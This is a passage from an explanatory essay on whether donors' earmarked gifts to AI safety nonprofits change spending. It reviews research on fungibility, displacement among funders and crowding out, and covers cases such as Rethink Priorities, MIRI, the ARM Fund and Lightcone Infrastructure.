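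As an earlier Mellon grant to the University of Pennsylvania shrank, Penn replaced it with its own money. Penn planned to keep paying for 40 dissertation fellowships a year after the grant ran out, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *mellon will run out of money for fellowships* (1992). This fits two explanations. Penn may have been willing to pay for the fellowships all along, in which case the Mellon money had been freeing up its budget for other things. Or Penn may have come to value the fellowships only because Mellon had started them, in which case the grant had a lasting effect on Penn's priorities.

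### Endowments that colleges couldn't spend

The 2008 financial crisis created an unusually clean test of whether organizations fill such gaps. Markets fell so far that many endowed gifts were "underwater," meaning they were worth less than the donors had given. Some states legally required colleges to cut spending from these funds. Other states had recently adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, the model law that also governs changes to gift restrictions. It let colleges keep spending from underwater funds if they did so prudently.

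Anderson's *What Constitutes Prudent Spending from Private College Endowments?* (2019) compared private colleges under the two rules. In the first fiscal year after the crisis, the colleges freed by the new law raised their endowment spending by 22 percent. The constrained colleges did not draw more from the unrestricted parts of their endowments to make up for what they had lost.

If a college's $10 million scholarship fund, which normally pays out $450,000 a year, drops to $8 million, the law might allow a payout of only $150,000. A college that has a scholarship budget in mind and treats all its money as one pot would take the missing $300,000 from its unrestricted endowment. It would also move $300,000 of its unrestricted money out of scholarships if a donor gave another $300,000 for them. Anderson's colleges didn't use unrestricted money to replace lost payouts, which makes it less likely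 that they routinely offset new restricted gifts.

This evidence is inconclusive because 2008 was an unusual year to have to find $300,000. The unrestricted endowment had also fallen, and trustees didn't know whether it would fall further. *The Effect of Endowments on Access to Selective Colleges and Universities* (Bulman, 2025) describes earlier research by Brown and colleagues, which found that universities tend to lower their endowment spending rates in downturns. A college that wanted to hoard cash may have been content with a law that required it to spend less. In a normal year, the same college might have readily covered the gap.

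Anderson's result also concerns money drawn from endowments, and a college can pay for scholarships from tuition or annual donations instead. Taking money from a program that has just received a donation is probably easier than finding money for one that has just lost funding, because the first doesn't require anyone to give anything up.

### Half of the endowment, a sixth of the growth

Over a longer period, colleges behave more like the charities GiveWell describes. Ronald Ehrenberg gives the example of a financial aid endowment that changes nothing. This situation is common, and Bulman has measured a similar result.

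In a 2018 survey, colleges reported that 49 percent of their endowment spending went to financial aid. Bulman studied what happens to aid when an endowment grows, using data on 201 selective private colleges and universities from 2003 to 2023. Some earned much better investment returns than others with similar rankings, for reasons that had little to do with how much they wanted to spend on students. When an endowment doubled, core spending rose by 23 percent, or about $15,000 per student, but only about 17 percent of that increase went to financial aid. Higher list prices for tuition, room and board canceled out most of the added aid.

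If the colleges assigned 49 cents of each new endowment dollar to aid, as they did on average, and aid rose by only 17 cents, they must have moved about 32 cents of other money out of aid. Even with this large offset, every college could still show its scholarship donors a named student for each gift.

The calculation is rough, though. Donors had not earmarked all of the 49 percent, since much endowment money is unrestricted and the colleges had chosen to spend some of it on aid. The survey figure is an average for one year, and colleges may have divided new money differently. Bulman also measured the effect of investment returns on the whole endowment, so the study doesn't show how the effect of a new scholarship gift would have compared with that of a new unrestricted one.

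Anderson studied colleges over one year of a crisis and Bulman over two decades, which may explain much of the difference in their findings. An administrator who would never cut scholarships because a donor had funded them can still let the aid budget grow more slowly than other spending for ten years.

### Endowments that the board controls

Some nonprofits also have board-designated endowments, which no donor has restricted. If donors' restrictions kept nonprofits from spending as they wished, nonprofits with these endowments should behave differently from those without them.

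*No Strings Attached* (Finley, Hall and Harrison, 2026) found no evidence that charities and universities offset restricted money. Having a board-designated endowment made no detectable difference to how closely an organization's spending on programs, administration or buildings followed its revenue. It also didn't seem to help the organization save for bad years.

This null result is consistent both with restrictions steering spending and with organizations offsetting them. Boards may treat their own designations almost as seriously as donors' restrictions, so that money stays where it was assigned even when no law requires it. A lab that has labeled $1 million "for interpretability" might then leave it there out of habit. Or the organizations may already have been able to work around donors' restrictions by moving other money, so that unrestricted money gave them no extra flexibility. The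 result also covers only broad types of spending, so money could have moved between programs without affecting it.

### Saving the difference

An organization can also offset an earmarked gift by saving its own money for a later year instead of moving it to another program. Suppose a lab planned to spend $2 million of its own money on interpretability and then gets $1 million earmarked for it. The lab spends the gift and $1.3 million of its own money, and puts the other $700,000 in reserve. Interpretability spending that year is $300,000 more than planned, and agent foundations gets nothing extra.

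Charities save a lot of what they receive. In *Spend or Save?*, Duquette (2017) tracked more than 13,000 charities over 26 years. When donations rose by a dollar over the previous year, charities spent about a quarter of it on services and saved almost 71 cents, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *When Gifts Soar, Charities Often Sock the Extra Money Away* (2018). When government grants rose by a dollar, they spent about 77 cents on services and saved less than 16.

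Duquette found that donors' restrictions on spending the money right away didn't cause the difference. Charities treated donations as long-term money and grants as payment for this year's work. The ALS Association also treated donations as long-term money in 2014, when it resisted calls to quickly spend the $98 million its ice-bucket challenge had brought in within a month. In *The Spend-Save Decision*, Jones, Kitching and colleagues (2013) also found that charities' spending changes by much less than their revenue.

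If the lab saves the money, the gift's effect depends on how the lab later spends the reserve. It might keep the three new interpretability researchers employed after the gift runs out, in which case the donor gets the full effect two years late. Or it might spend the $700,000 on agent foundations, which would offset the gift after a delay. A donor who checks the interpretability budget after one year can't tell which will happen. Either way, the delay is a loss to a donor who thinks the next few years matter most for AI safety.

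The 71 cents probably overstates how much of a gift charities save permanently. It measures saving only in the year that donations rise, and because donations vary from year to year, a careful manager will save some of a good year's money for a bad one. In Walsh's study, recipients of MacKenzie Scott's gifts raised their spending by about the full value of the gift within two years. Duquette's figures also combine all donations, so they don't show whether a charity saves more of its flexible money when it receives an earmarked gift.

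### Restrictions in the arts

Art museums depend heavily on restricted gifts. Yermack's *Donor Governance and Financial Management in Prominent US Art Museums* found that museums under strong donor restrictions spent relatively less on administration and more on programs. Restricted gifts also seemed to make museums more stable while giving their managers less flexibility.

If managers could fully undo restrictions, this pattern should not appear. But it could also arise because donors who dislike administration choose museums that spend little on it. And Walsh found that a large *unrestricted* gift barely changed overhead's share of spending, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that restrictions hold administrative spending down.

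Other research on the arts finds that restrictions constrain nonprofits in a way donors wouldn't like. ChiaKo Hung and Jessica Berrett studied arts and culture nonprofits from 2011 to 2018 and found that those with more restricted money produced less, The NonProfit Times reports. Permanent restrictions accounted for most of this relationship, which became more positive as temporary restrictions made up more of the total.

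Permanent gifts include buildings, artworks and endowments from which the organization may spend only the income. A museum that receives a $5 million painting has $5 million more in restricted assets but no more money for exhibitions. So Hung and Berrett's result may mostly reflect the form of the gift. A donor who pays for two years of interpretability salaries is making a temporarily restricted gift, and has less reason to worry about the finding.

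### Why tax returns can't show it

None of these studies measures how much a gift to one program steers what a multi-program nonprofit does. Ehrenberg and colleagues came closest, because they could see how many students in the same field the university funded with its own money. But they had only headcounts and one year of changes, and no unrestricted gift for comparison.

The main reason is that most research on US nonprofits relies on the Form 990 tax return, which gives only a total balance of donor-restricted money. A lab with $1 million restricted to interpretability and a lab with $1 million restricted to agent foundations would report the same number on the same line. Charities also describe their three largest programs on the form and give the cost of each, but the form doesn't show which gifts paid for them or how much flexible money each one received. Charities decide for themselves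 what counts as a program, so a lab can report all of its research as one.

Researchers therefore study the categories that the form reports separately. In *Revenue Structure and Spending Behavior in Nonprofit Organizations*, Shon, Hamidullah and McDougle used data on 16,035 nonprofits. They could relate the nonprofits' sources of income to administrative and personnel spending, but not to spending on particular research teams.

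Universities report more detail to the National Science Foundation, including research spending by field and source. But the category for their own contribution mixes endowment income, gifts and other money. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman interviewed university offices for *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (2016), found that the offices didn't all report the same things in this category, and left it out of their analysis. It made up 19 percent of research spending, and it is the money that a university would move to offset a grant.

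Nonprofits hold the records that could settle the question. A finance director can usually see each program's restricted and flexible money for several years, and could compare what happened after earmarked and unrestricted gifts of similar size. The comparison would still be skewed because donors earmark gifts for programs that are already growing. Until someone publishes one, donors to a small research nonprofit have to rely on evidence from settings that differ from it in size, purpose or both.

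| Setting | Estimate | What it implies for a small research nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students at 200 US universities, 1983–84 (Ehrenberg and colleagues) | 100 more outside-funded students displaced 22 to 23 university-funded ones | Expect some offset, mostly where flexible money already pays for the same work |
| Research assistants at the same universities | 100 more from outside displaced about 20 of the university's own, but only 9 university-funded students of all kinds | An earmark for one type of job or one method is easier to undo than an earmark for a whole agenda |
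| University research budgets (Connolly) | No offset; internal and external money raised each other over time | Winning a grant may help a team get more of the organization's own money |
| Private colleges after the 2008 crash (Anderson) | No extra unrestricted endowment spending to replace lost restricted money | Managers may leave flexible money where it is, and may not rescue a program when its grant ends |
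| 201 selective private colleges, 2003–2023 (Bulman) | 49 percent of endowment spending went to aid, but only about 17 percent of the spending growth from higher returns | Records of what a gift paid for are weak evidence that the program grew |
| Nonprofits with board-designated endowments (Finley and colleagues) | No detectable difference in spending | Little guidance, since both sticky money and easy offset would explain it |
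| 13,000 US charities over 26 years (Duquette) | About 71 cents of an added donated dollar saved in the first year | Look at reserves as well as other programs, and check again after two or three years |
| Major US art museums (Yermack) | Strong restrictions went with less administration and more program spending | Restrictions may favor programs over overhead, but this doesn't show that they favor one program over another |

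## Do other funders cancel the donor's choice?

An earmark can fail even when the organization does everything the donor asked. Suppose an interpretability team plans to spend $2 million next year and has raised $1.2 million. A large grantmaker intends to cover whatever the team still needs, currently $800,000. Then a donor gives the team $100,000. The team mentions the gift in its application, the grantmaker pays $700,000 instead, and the team still ends up with $2 million.

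The grantmaker gives its spare $100,000 to the next project on its list, perhaps a policy group in Washington. The donor gave to the interpretability team but in effect funded the policy group.

| Gift to the team | Grantmaker pays the team | Team's budget | Freed for the grantmaker's other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800,000 | $2.0m | – |
| $100,000 | $700,000 | $2.0m | $100,000 |
| $1 million | Nothing | $2.2m | $800,000 |

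The grantmaker can't withdraw more than it planned to give, so a gift larger than the planned grant still raises the team's budget. The same is true of a gift larger than the flexible money a lab can move away from the team.

An earmark can leave the organization with less money than an unrestricted gift would. Suppose the team belongs to a lab that also works on agent foundations, which the grantmaker doesn't fund. If the lab split an unrestricted $100,000 evenly between the two areas, the grantmaker would give $50,000 less for interpretability, and the lab would be $50,000 better off. If the donor earmarked the whole gift for interpretability, the grantmaker would give $100,000 less, so the lab would gain nothing, and its interpretability spending would be the same as with the unrestricted gift.

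This assumes that the team needs only $2 million. The team might instead use the gift to hire another researcher and still ask the grantmaker for $800,000. If the grantmaker thinks the extra researcher is worth having, it has no reason to cut its grant, and the team's budget grows by the full amount of the gift.

### Everyone wants to pay last

Funders know about this problem and sometimes try to exploit it. Lightcone Commons, a platform for sharing the cost of grants, says that nonprofit funders want to pay last, because whatever other people cover leaves them more money for the things that only they care about. It contrasts them with investors, who want to get into a great company first because early money buys more equity.

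If two funders each wait for the other to pay, the team may run out of money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, objects to such waiting in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. He argues that a donor who pays only when a project is otherwise in trouble rewards organizations for putting their best work at risk and punishes those that protect it. He calls such waiting "defecting," the game theory term for breaking a cooperative arrangement.

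Lightcone Commons deals with the problem of funders waiting for each other to pay by splitting the cost between them. When two funders want the same project, each pays in proportion to what it gives in that round. If one is giving $3 million and the other $1 million, the first pays $300,000 of a $400,000 project and the second pays $100,000.

But splitting the cost doesn't get rid of displacement. If the larger funder would have paid the full $400,000 alone, the smaller funder's $100,000 still frees $100,000 for the larger funder's other projects. The platform lets funders simulate how everyone would distribute their money before committing any of their own, so the smaller funder gets some warning if the project would be fully funded anyway.

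### Who funds AI safety at the end of 2026

Displacement is more likely when a few funders are looking at the same teams, and AI safety has few grantmakers. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people made grants in the field, together directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Hazell expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. Even at $300 million, each grantmaker would direct $5 million to $10 million a year on average. People in that position can find out fairly easily who else is funding a team.

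Coefficient Giving has long been the largest of these funders. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Some organizations depend on it heavily. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, a $36 million Coefficient Giving grant sustains Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be untrustworthy.

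Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn created the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which relies on outside recommenders to judge applications. The software behind Lightcone Commons has helped distribute more than $100 million through SFF and Lightspeed Grants. As an SFF recommender in 2021, Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applicants, but by 2025 many good ones were outgrowing SFF's ability to support them.

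Some smaller funders look for specific kinds of work. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation offered around $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for projects on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could far outspend all of them. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 2.5 cents for every $100 it held. Its giving has since accelerated. In early December, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026).

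Much of this money isn't for AI safety, though. Only one of the OpenAI Foundation's three initial programs, AI Resilience, focuses on reducing AI's risks as well as increasing its benefits. In September 2026 the foundation announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). In October it gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

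Employees of frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, are the newest large group of donors. Anthropic went public in the autumn (Chen 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*), so many of its employees should find it easier to turn shares into donations.

Nan Ransohoff estimated with "napkin math" that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would give about $37 billion more a year (quoted in Kling, 2026, *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026*). Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic both went public.

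Both figures cover every cause, but if even 2 percent of $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $800 million a year, perhaps more than the whole field received when Hazell wrote. A donor who earmarks $100,000 for an interpretability team in 2027 may be much more likely to displace another funder than one who did so in 2024.

### Two funds with the same applicants

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) warns donors about displacement. It makes grants only for AI safety, and a gift to it is legally restricted to that fund. After payment processing fees, every dollar goes to an AI safety project.

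But some applicants probably also apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety and other work on existential risks, such as biosecurity. The ARM Fund therefore tells donors that their gifts are likely to "(indirectly) free up" some of that fund's resources. The two funds also share people, including Caleb Parikh, who has worked on ARM Fund grants while serving as a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund.

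Suppose an AI safety researcher asks both the ARM Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund for $50,000, and either would agree. If the ARM Fund pays, the Long-Term Future Fund has $50,000 left for its next-best applicant. The donor has lost little if that applicant also works on AI safety, but if the applicant studies pandemics, a gift restricted to AI safety has added $50,000 to biosecurity, even though both funds kept their promises.

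### How GiveWell prices displacement

A gift that displaces someone else's money isn't wasted, because the other funder spends that money on something. What the donor loses is the difference in value between the target and the other funder's next-best project. Let *p* be the chance that another funder would have paid for the target, and *v* the value of a dollar in that funder's next-best project compared with a dollar in the target. Then each donated dollar is worth:

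1 − *p* + *pv*

GiveWell makes this kind of estimate when it compares health programs. In a 2024 blog post, it gave figures for Malaria Consortium's program of preventive malaria drugs in Togo and in Sokoto State, Nigeria. The most likely replacement funders were the Global Fund, a large international health fund, and the US President's Malaria Initiative. GiveWell estimated a 20 percent chance that one of them would fund the program instead in Sokoto, and a 65 percent chance in Togo. It considered displaced Global Fund money about 14 percent as valuable as money spent on the malaria program, and displaced government money 5 percent as valuable.

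With *v* at 0.14, the formula gives these results:

| | Sokoto | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that another large funder would pay | 20% | 65% |
| Value left in each dollar after displacement | 83 cents | 44 cents |
| GiveWell's overall estimate, compared with cash transfers | about 30 times | about 11 times |
| Implied estimate with no displacement | about 36 times | about 25 times |

The last row is a rough calculation that ignores any effect on government spending, but it suggests that displacement accounts for a large part of the gap between the two places. A dollar for Togo loses 56 percent of its value to displacement among funders, far more than the 5 percent GiveWell used to deduct for offsets *inside* an organization.

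A commenter asked whether GiveWell was pulling its probabilities "out of a hat." A GiveWell employee replied that they were necessarily subjective guesses, based partly on conversations with governments and funders. GiveWell publishes ranges around these guesses and has occasionally checked whether programs it turned down found other funding. An AI safety grantmaker could check on its rejected applicants in the same way.

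GiveWell values displaced money differently depending on the funder. It estimated that a marginal dollar at the Global Fund did about 4.5 times as much good as a cash transfer, but one at Gavi, an international vaccine funder, did only about twice as much, because Gavi had been so successful at raising money. Displacing a rich funder is worse than displacing a poor one, because the rich funder has already paid for its best projects.

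Coefficient Giving's commitment of $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028 raises the same issue for other donors. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) acknowledges that more money lowers the value of GiveWell's marginal grants, but expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can fund. If that's right, other donors' money can still increase total funding.

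AI safety has no agreed unit of value like a cash transfer, so donors have to estimate *v* themselves. Suppose a grantmaker had an even chance of funding the interpretability team anyway. A donor gets 90 cents of value per dollar if she thinks the grantmaker's next project is 80 percent as good as the team's work, and 50 cents if she thinks it is worthless.

### Donors who give less because nobody asks

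Other funders can also give less without making any decision about the team. In the classic theory of *crowding out*, taxpayers see that a government grant is supporting a charity with their money, so they cut their own donations to it. This requires donors to know and care about the grant, and many probably don't.

The economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne suspected that charities were responding instead. *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* models people who have some wish to give but act on it only when a charity asks. Managers may see asking as a "necessary evil," and a grant lets them do less of it while still providing more services than before.

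They tested this on the tax returns of 233 arts organizations and 534 social service organizations from 1982 to 1998. Popular charities tend both to win grants and to raise money energetically. After correcting for this, they found that an extra $1,000 in grants cut fundraising spending by $265 at arts organizations and $54 at social service organizations.

That left open how much the charities lost in donations. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, followed 8,062 charities, mostly in social services and housing, between 1985 and 2002. For each extra $1,000 in grants:

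- Donors' direct response added $45, a slight increase.
- The charity spent $137 less on fundraising, which cost it $772 in donations.
- Donations therefore fell by $727 overall, and the charity ended up $410 better off, counting what it saved on fundraising.

In the main estimate, reduced fundraising explains the entire loss. When the analysis included different types of charity, donors choosing to give less accounted for up to 30 percent of it. Each dollar of fundraising brought in more than five dollars, so charities gave up a good deal of money by cutting back.

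*Charitable Giving Responses to Education Budgets* (Meer and Tajali, 2021) found the same pattern among schoolteachers. On the website DonorsChoose, US public school teachers ask strangers to pay for books, classroom supplies and technology. Meer and Tajali matched those requests with the budgets of the teachers' school districts. Unlike a tax return, the website shows what the teachers asked for, so the researchers could separate a fall in requests from a fall in generosity.

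Districts got fewer donations when their budgets grew because of school finance reforms or their exposure to state funding. In the raw data, districts with growing budgets got more donations, but this doesn't show that public money attracts private money, since a prosperous area may spend more on schools and also have more generous residents. The positive relationship faded as the researchers controlled more closely for local conditions.

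A 1 percent rise in school spending, about $340,000 for the average district, reduced donations by $410. Teachers asked for $603 less, which by itself would have cut donations by $546, more than the whole drop. The $410 is a noticeable sum for the kinds of things these donations buy, since the average teacher spends $479 a year of their own money on the classroom. It is trivial compared with the school budget, but most of that budget pays for things like salaries, which nobody funds through DonorsChoose. Outside money seems to displace other money mainly when both would pay for the same thing.

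An interpretability team could easily behave like the teachers. If it receives $1 million in March, its director may decide not to spend April writing an application to SFF. SFF then gives the team nothing, even though SFF never decided to withdraw. The donor can partly prevent this by asking the director to apply anyway. Andreoni and Payne similarly suggest that governments could require charities to match part of a grant with new donations.

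These studies probably understate how much AI safety funders themselves react to an organization's other funding. A professional grantmaker considering $800,000 for a team will want to know how much money the team already has, while someone who gives $50 to a food bank doesn't check its government grants first.

### Gifts that attract other gifts

A gift can also bring in other money, which economists call *crowding in* and GiveWell calls leverage. GiveWell compares funders to guests buying from a wedding registry. If one guest buys the toaster, nobody else needs to, but if guests have bought 6 of the 12 place settings the couple wants, another guest may buy the rest to complete the set. An AI safety team might need $600,000 to open. Once one donor has committed $400,000, the last $200,000 looks much more useful to other donors.

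Other donors can also take a gift as a sign that an organization is good. Heutel, cited by Meer and Tajali, found that government grants attracted private donations, especially to younger charities, whose quality donors have had less time to judge. The same effect may partly explain the further donations that followed MacKenzie Scott's gifts. Mowshowitz thinks a donor who personally knows a little-known researcher can give "social proof" that a distant foundation can't.

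An earmark might strengthen this signal. If a lab has five programs, a gift restricted to interpretability shows that the donor thinks that particular team is worth funding, whereas a large unrestricted gift shows only that the donor trusts the lab.

The effect is sometimes large enough to change GiveWell's estimates. In 2017 GiveWell began to formally estimate leverage (drawing in other funders' money) and funging (displacing it) for every charity it recommended. GiveWell reports that one charity that treated parasitic worms then looked 1.2 times as cost-effective as before, because such programs tend to draw in government money.

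But if a $100,000 gift persuades SFF to add $100,000 to the same team, that money is taken from some other applicant. That's a gain only if the team is better than that applicant, and even then the gain is smaller than $100,000 of new money would bring. The gain would be larger if the gift persuaded an Anthropic employee to donate money that would otherwise have sat in an investment account for years.

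### Targets that large funders won't support

Displacement should be smallest for work that large funders don't know about, can't easily assess or don't believe in, because a grantmaker can't withdraw money it was never going to give. Mowshowitz advises donors who understand a project to be more excited about it the harder it is for others to understand.

But as Mowshowitz also points out, large funders have probably already paid for the obviously good projects, and the rest include some they missed and many they turned down for good reasons. Low displacement is a good sign if the donor knows why others haven't paid, for example because the researcher has never applied for a grant. Otherwise it may mean that other funders had good reasons to turn the project down.

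Funders also miss projects because they don't have enough staff. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving in that area over the previous year or two. But when the team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. The staff shortage may have eased since then. But if a funder is short of staff time rather than money, the money displaced by a donor's gift may go unspent for a while, and its value then depends on what the funder finds later.

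Disagreement about research agendas is probably more lasting. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, the researcher Dan Braun (2026) argued that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious safety research. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been "pretty bad" for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. A grantmaker who held that view would set aside nothing for an interpretability team, so a donor's $1 million would not free any of that grantmaker's money.

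When a donation does displace a grantmaker's money, the donor loses more if they disagree with the grantmaker's other choices, as with an offset inside a lab. If a grantmaker would probably have funded the interpretability team anyway (*p* = 0.8) and the donor thinks the rest of its portfolio is useless (*v* = 0), only 20 cents of each dollar, on average, funds work the donor values.

Finally, the large funders may not always have the money to fill the gap. Chen points out that lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation depend on the value of AI companies, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed too. When Chen asked how likely the labs' valuations or revenue were to fall by around 80 percent within two years, one commenter thought the chances were "not that low" and cited an estimate of 10 percent from Anthropic's model Claude. If that happened, several funders might cut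 their grants at once. A donor whose wealth didn't depend on AI would then displace much less of other funders' money, because the grantmaker that had planned to cover the team's last $800,000 might no longer be able to.

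## What AI safety organizations have done with directed money

Rethink Priorities, which researches animal welfare, AI and several other causes, has made its donors an unusually specific promise about offsetting earmarked gifts. Donors can restrict a gift to a department or project, and the accounts will show that it went there. When a donor asked whether other funding would be shifted to offset such a gift, the organization answered that an earmark fails only if it changes how the organization divides its unrestricted money. Under its plans at the time, gifts for AI or animal welfare wouldn't change that division, but gifts for other areas could. A worried donor could say so, and Rethink Priorities could then raise the area's budget by the size of the gift.

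Suppose an area has a budget of $2 million and a donor earmarks $100,000 for it. If Rethink Priorities raises the budget to $2.1 million, pass-through is a full dollar per dollar given, and the donor can check this against the budget set before the gift. Next year's budget is harder to check because no figure for it existed before the gift. Rethink Priorities might then increase the area's budget by less than it would have if the donor had given nothing, and this would not break any promise.

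The offer helps only donors who know to ask for it. Rethink Priorities also didn't say why gifts for AI would not be offset. The AI department may have received so little unrestricted money that there was little to withdraw, or its managers may have intended to leave that money alone. The first reason holds as long as the department's funding stays the same, but if the second is correct, new managers could decide differently.

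Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, made donors a weaker promise in their early years. They shared a parent charity and asked donors to say which project a gift was for. Someone pointed out that earmarks often don't work when a charity also has unrestricted money, and asked how much of the parent's money was unrestricted and whether all of it would go to one favored project. A person helping the charity with its policy replied that the staff knew about the problem and would be upfront about it with anyone who earmarked, but made no commitment about the budget.

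In the same discussion, a person with decades of experience in charities begged donors not to earmark at all, because of the paperwork. Others answered that the projects were separate organizations that shared a legal parent. If so, the earmark only determined where the parent forwarded the money, as with the UN Foundation and the Stop Tuberculosis Partnership.

### MIRI's last dollars

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, seems less interested in earmarks. In a forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal view, not MIRI's policy, wrote that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should send MIRI less of their money, because it wants to stay free to try unusual projects that mostly won't work. Another user had asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. MIRI publishes only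 some of this, so a donor who paid for one project would have trouble finding out what happened to the others.

The employee's account of how MIRI pays for projects is more encouraging for donors who want to earmark. The staff first decide whether a project is worth doing, then look for the money. They can allocate one pool of money more or less freely, and if it falls short, they can pitch the project to allies who might fund it specifically. Some United Ways apply designated gifts before other money, but on this account, earmarked gifts to MIRI tend to come after the flexible money has run short, so they have little left to displace.

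But MIRI now has far more money that it can spend as it chooses. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its December 2025 fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors and a $1.6 million match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI mentions no restriction on either gift and says its reserves have roughly tripled. It should therefore run short less often, so someone who offers $200,000 for a particular MIRI project in 2027 is more likely to be paying for something MIRI would have funded anyway.

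The anonymous gift also makes it hard for the small donors to know how much they added. MIRI had set a goal of $6 million and, by its count in January, had raised a little over half. The donor offered the $2.9 million to complete the goal. If the donor would have filled whatever gap remained, another $1,000 from a small donor in December would have reduced the January gift by $1,000. But the donor may have been willing to give about $2.9 million regardless, and only those involved could know which is true.

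### The same gift by two routes

A gift can also lose its legal restriction before it reaches the organization. The ARM Fund tells donors that it legally restricts their gifts to AI safety. However, its page on the donation platform Every.org, *AI Risk Mitigation Fund*, says the platform must pass gifts to the fund's parent charity "on an unrestricted basis," whatever the donor has designated. The parent charity can still honor the donor's wish, and presumably does, but whether a gift is legally restricted could depend on which website the donor used.

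None of these organizations has a rule as explicit as the United Ways' formulas, and only Rethink Priorities offers to do anything about its other money:

| Recipient | Commitment about flexible money | What a donor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Can raise an area's budget by the size of the gift if the donor asks | This year's budget before and after the gift |
| Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours in their early years | None, but promised to be open about offset | How much of the parent's money was unrestricted, if it answered |
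| MIRI, according to one employee | None, and wants to stay flexible | Some outputs and some budget figures |
| ARM Fund | None needed inside the fund, since it supports only AI safety | The list of grants, but not what other funds would have paid for |

### A grant for one website

Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit, runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish and debate their work. In September 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $4.5 million over two years for Lightcone's general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. Lightcone could spend the money on the forum, an office space for researchers, or any of its other work.

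The following year, Open Philanthropy was more selective. It recommended $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects." The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. Open Philanthropy still labeled the whole sum general support, so Lightcone may not have been legally restricted in how it spent the money, and "new projects" could cover many things. But Lightcone must have understood that it would need other funders for the rest of its work.

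The larger grant averaged almost $1.3 million a year. By late 2024, LessWrong cost Lightcone Infrastructure more than $1 million a year to run. If the forum cost about the same in 2023, Open Philanthropy was offering enough to cover most or all of it. Lightcone could then have spent other donors' unrestricted money on its other projects without redirecting any of the grant, as any organization can when one funder pays for a whole program.

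The rest of Lightcone did survive. Its largest project became Lighthaven, a former hotel property that it bought for $16.5 million, renovated for about $6 million and now rents out for conferences and research programs. In 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure spent $3.1 million of donations:

| Use of donated money in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7m |
| Lighthaven's costs beyond its $3.2 million of revenue | $0.4m |
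| Interest on Lighthaven's mortgage, postponed from 2024 | $1.0m |

Lighthaven thus absorbed about 45 percent of the donations. Without the late interest payment, it would have been 19 percent.

Because of that 45 percent, a donor who cares only about LessWrong might earmark a gift to keep it out of the campus mortgage, but this wouldn't protect the forum if the mortgage went unpaid. The forum and the campus share an owner, and Lightcone has warned that a default would disrupt work on LessWrong even if the forum's team survived.

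The choice of program matters even less when an organization is close to shutting down. In December 2025, Lightcone expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. It would have tried to find a good home for LessWrong's content, but its head, Oliver Habryka, didn't expect to run the site on a much smaller budget. An unrestricted gift that brought Lightcone up to that amount could have preserved far more LessWrong work than the gift itself would buy, so pass-through to LessWrong could be above one without an earmark. Donors on one platform alone eventually gave $1.46 million, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*.

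Lightcone could also offset a gift by moving staff to other projects. Its 2025 budget listed all six core staff on a single $1.4 million line, about $233,000 each. Habryka guessed that about 65 percent of their work would go to LessWrong, but warned that this might change drastically. If someone gave $200,000 for LessWrong and Lightcone moved one of the six to another project, the forum would be no better off, and the salary line would not change.

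Lightcone could reassign staff more easily than a lab full of specialists could. It deliberately hires generalists, and the people who built LessWrong went on to manage the hotel renovation. An interpretability team is harder to reassign, so an earmark for one is probably safer than an earmark for a website that anyone on the staff can work on.

### What Open Philanthropy's split changed

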